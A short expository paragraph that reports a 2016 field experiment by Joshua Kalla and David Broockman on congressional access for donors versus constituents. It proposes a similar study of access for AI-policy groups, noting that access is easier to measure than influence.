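Researchers can measure access to lawmakers more easily than influence over them. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Each request described the attendees, at random, as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior figures were three to four times as likely to attend when the office expected donors. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI policy, requesting meetings for safety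 researchers, start-up founders and ordinary constituents. The results would show which groups get access to Congress, but not whether they influence its decisions.
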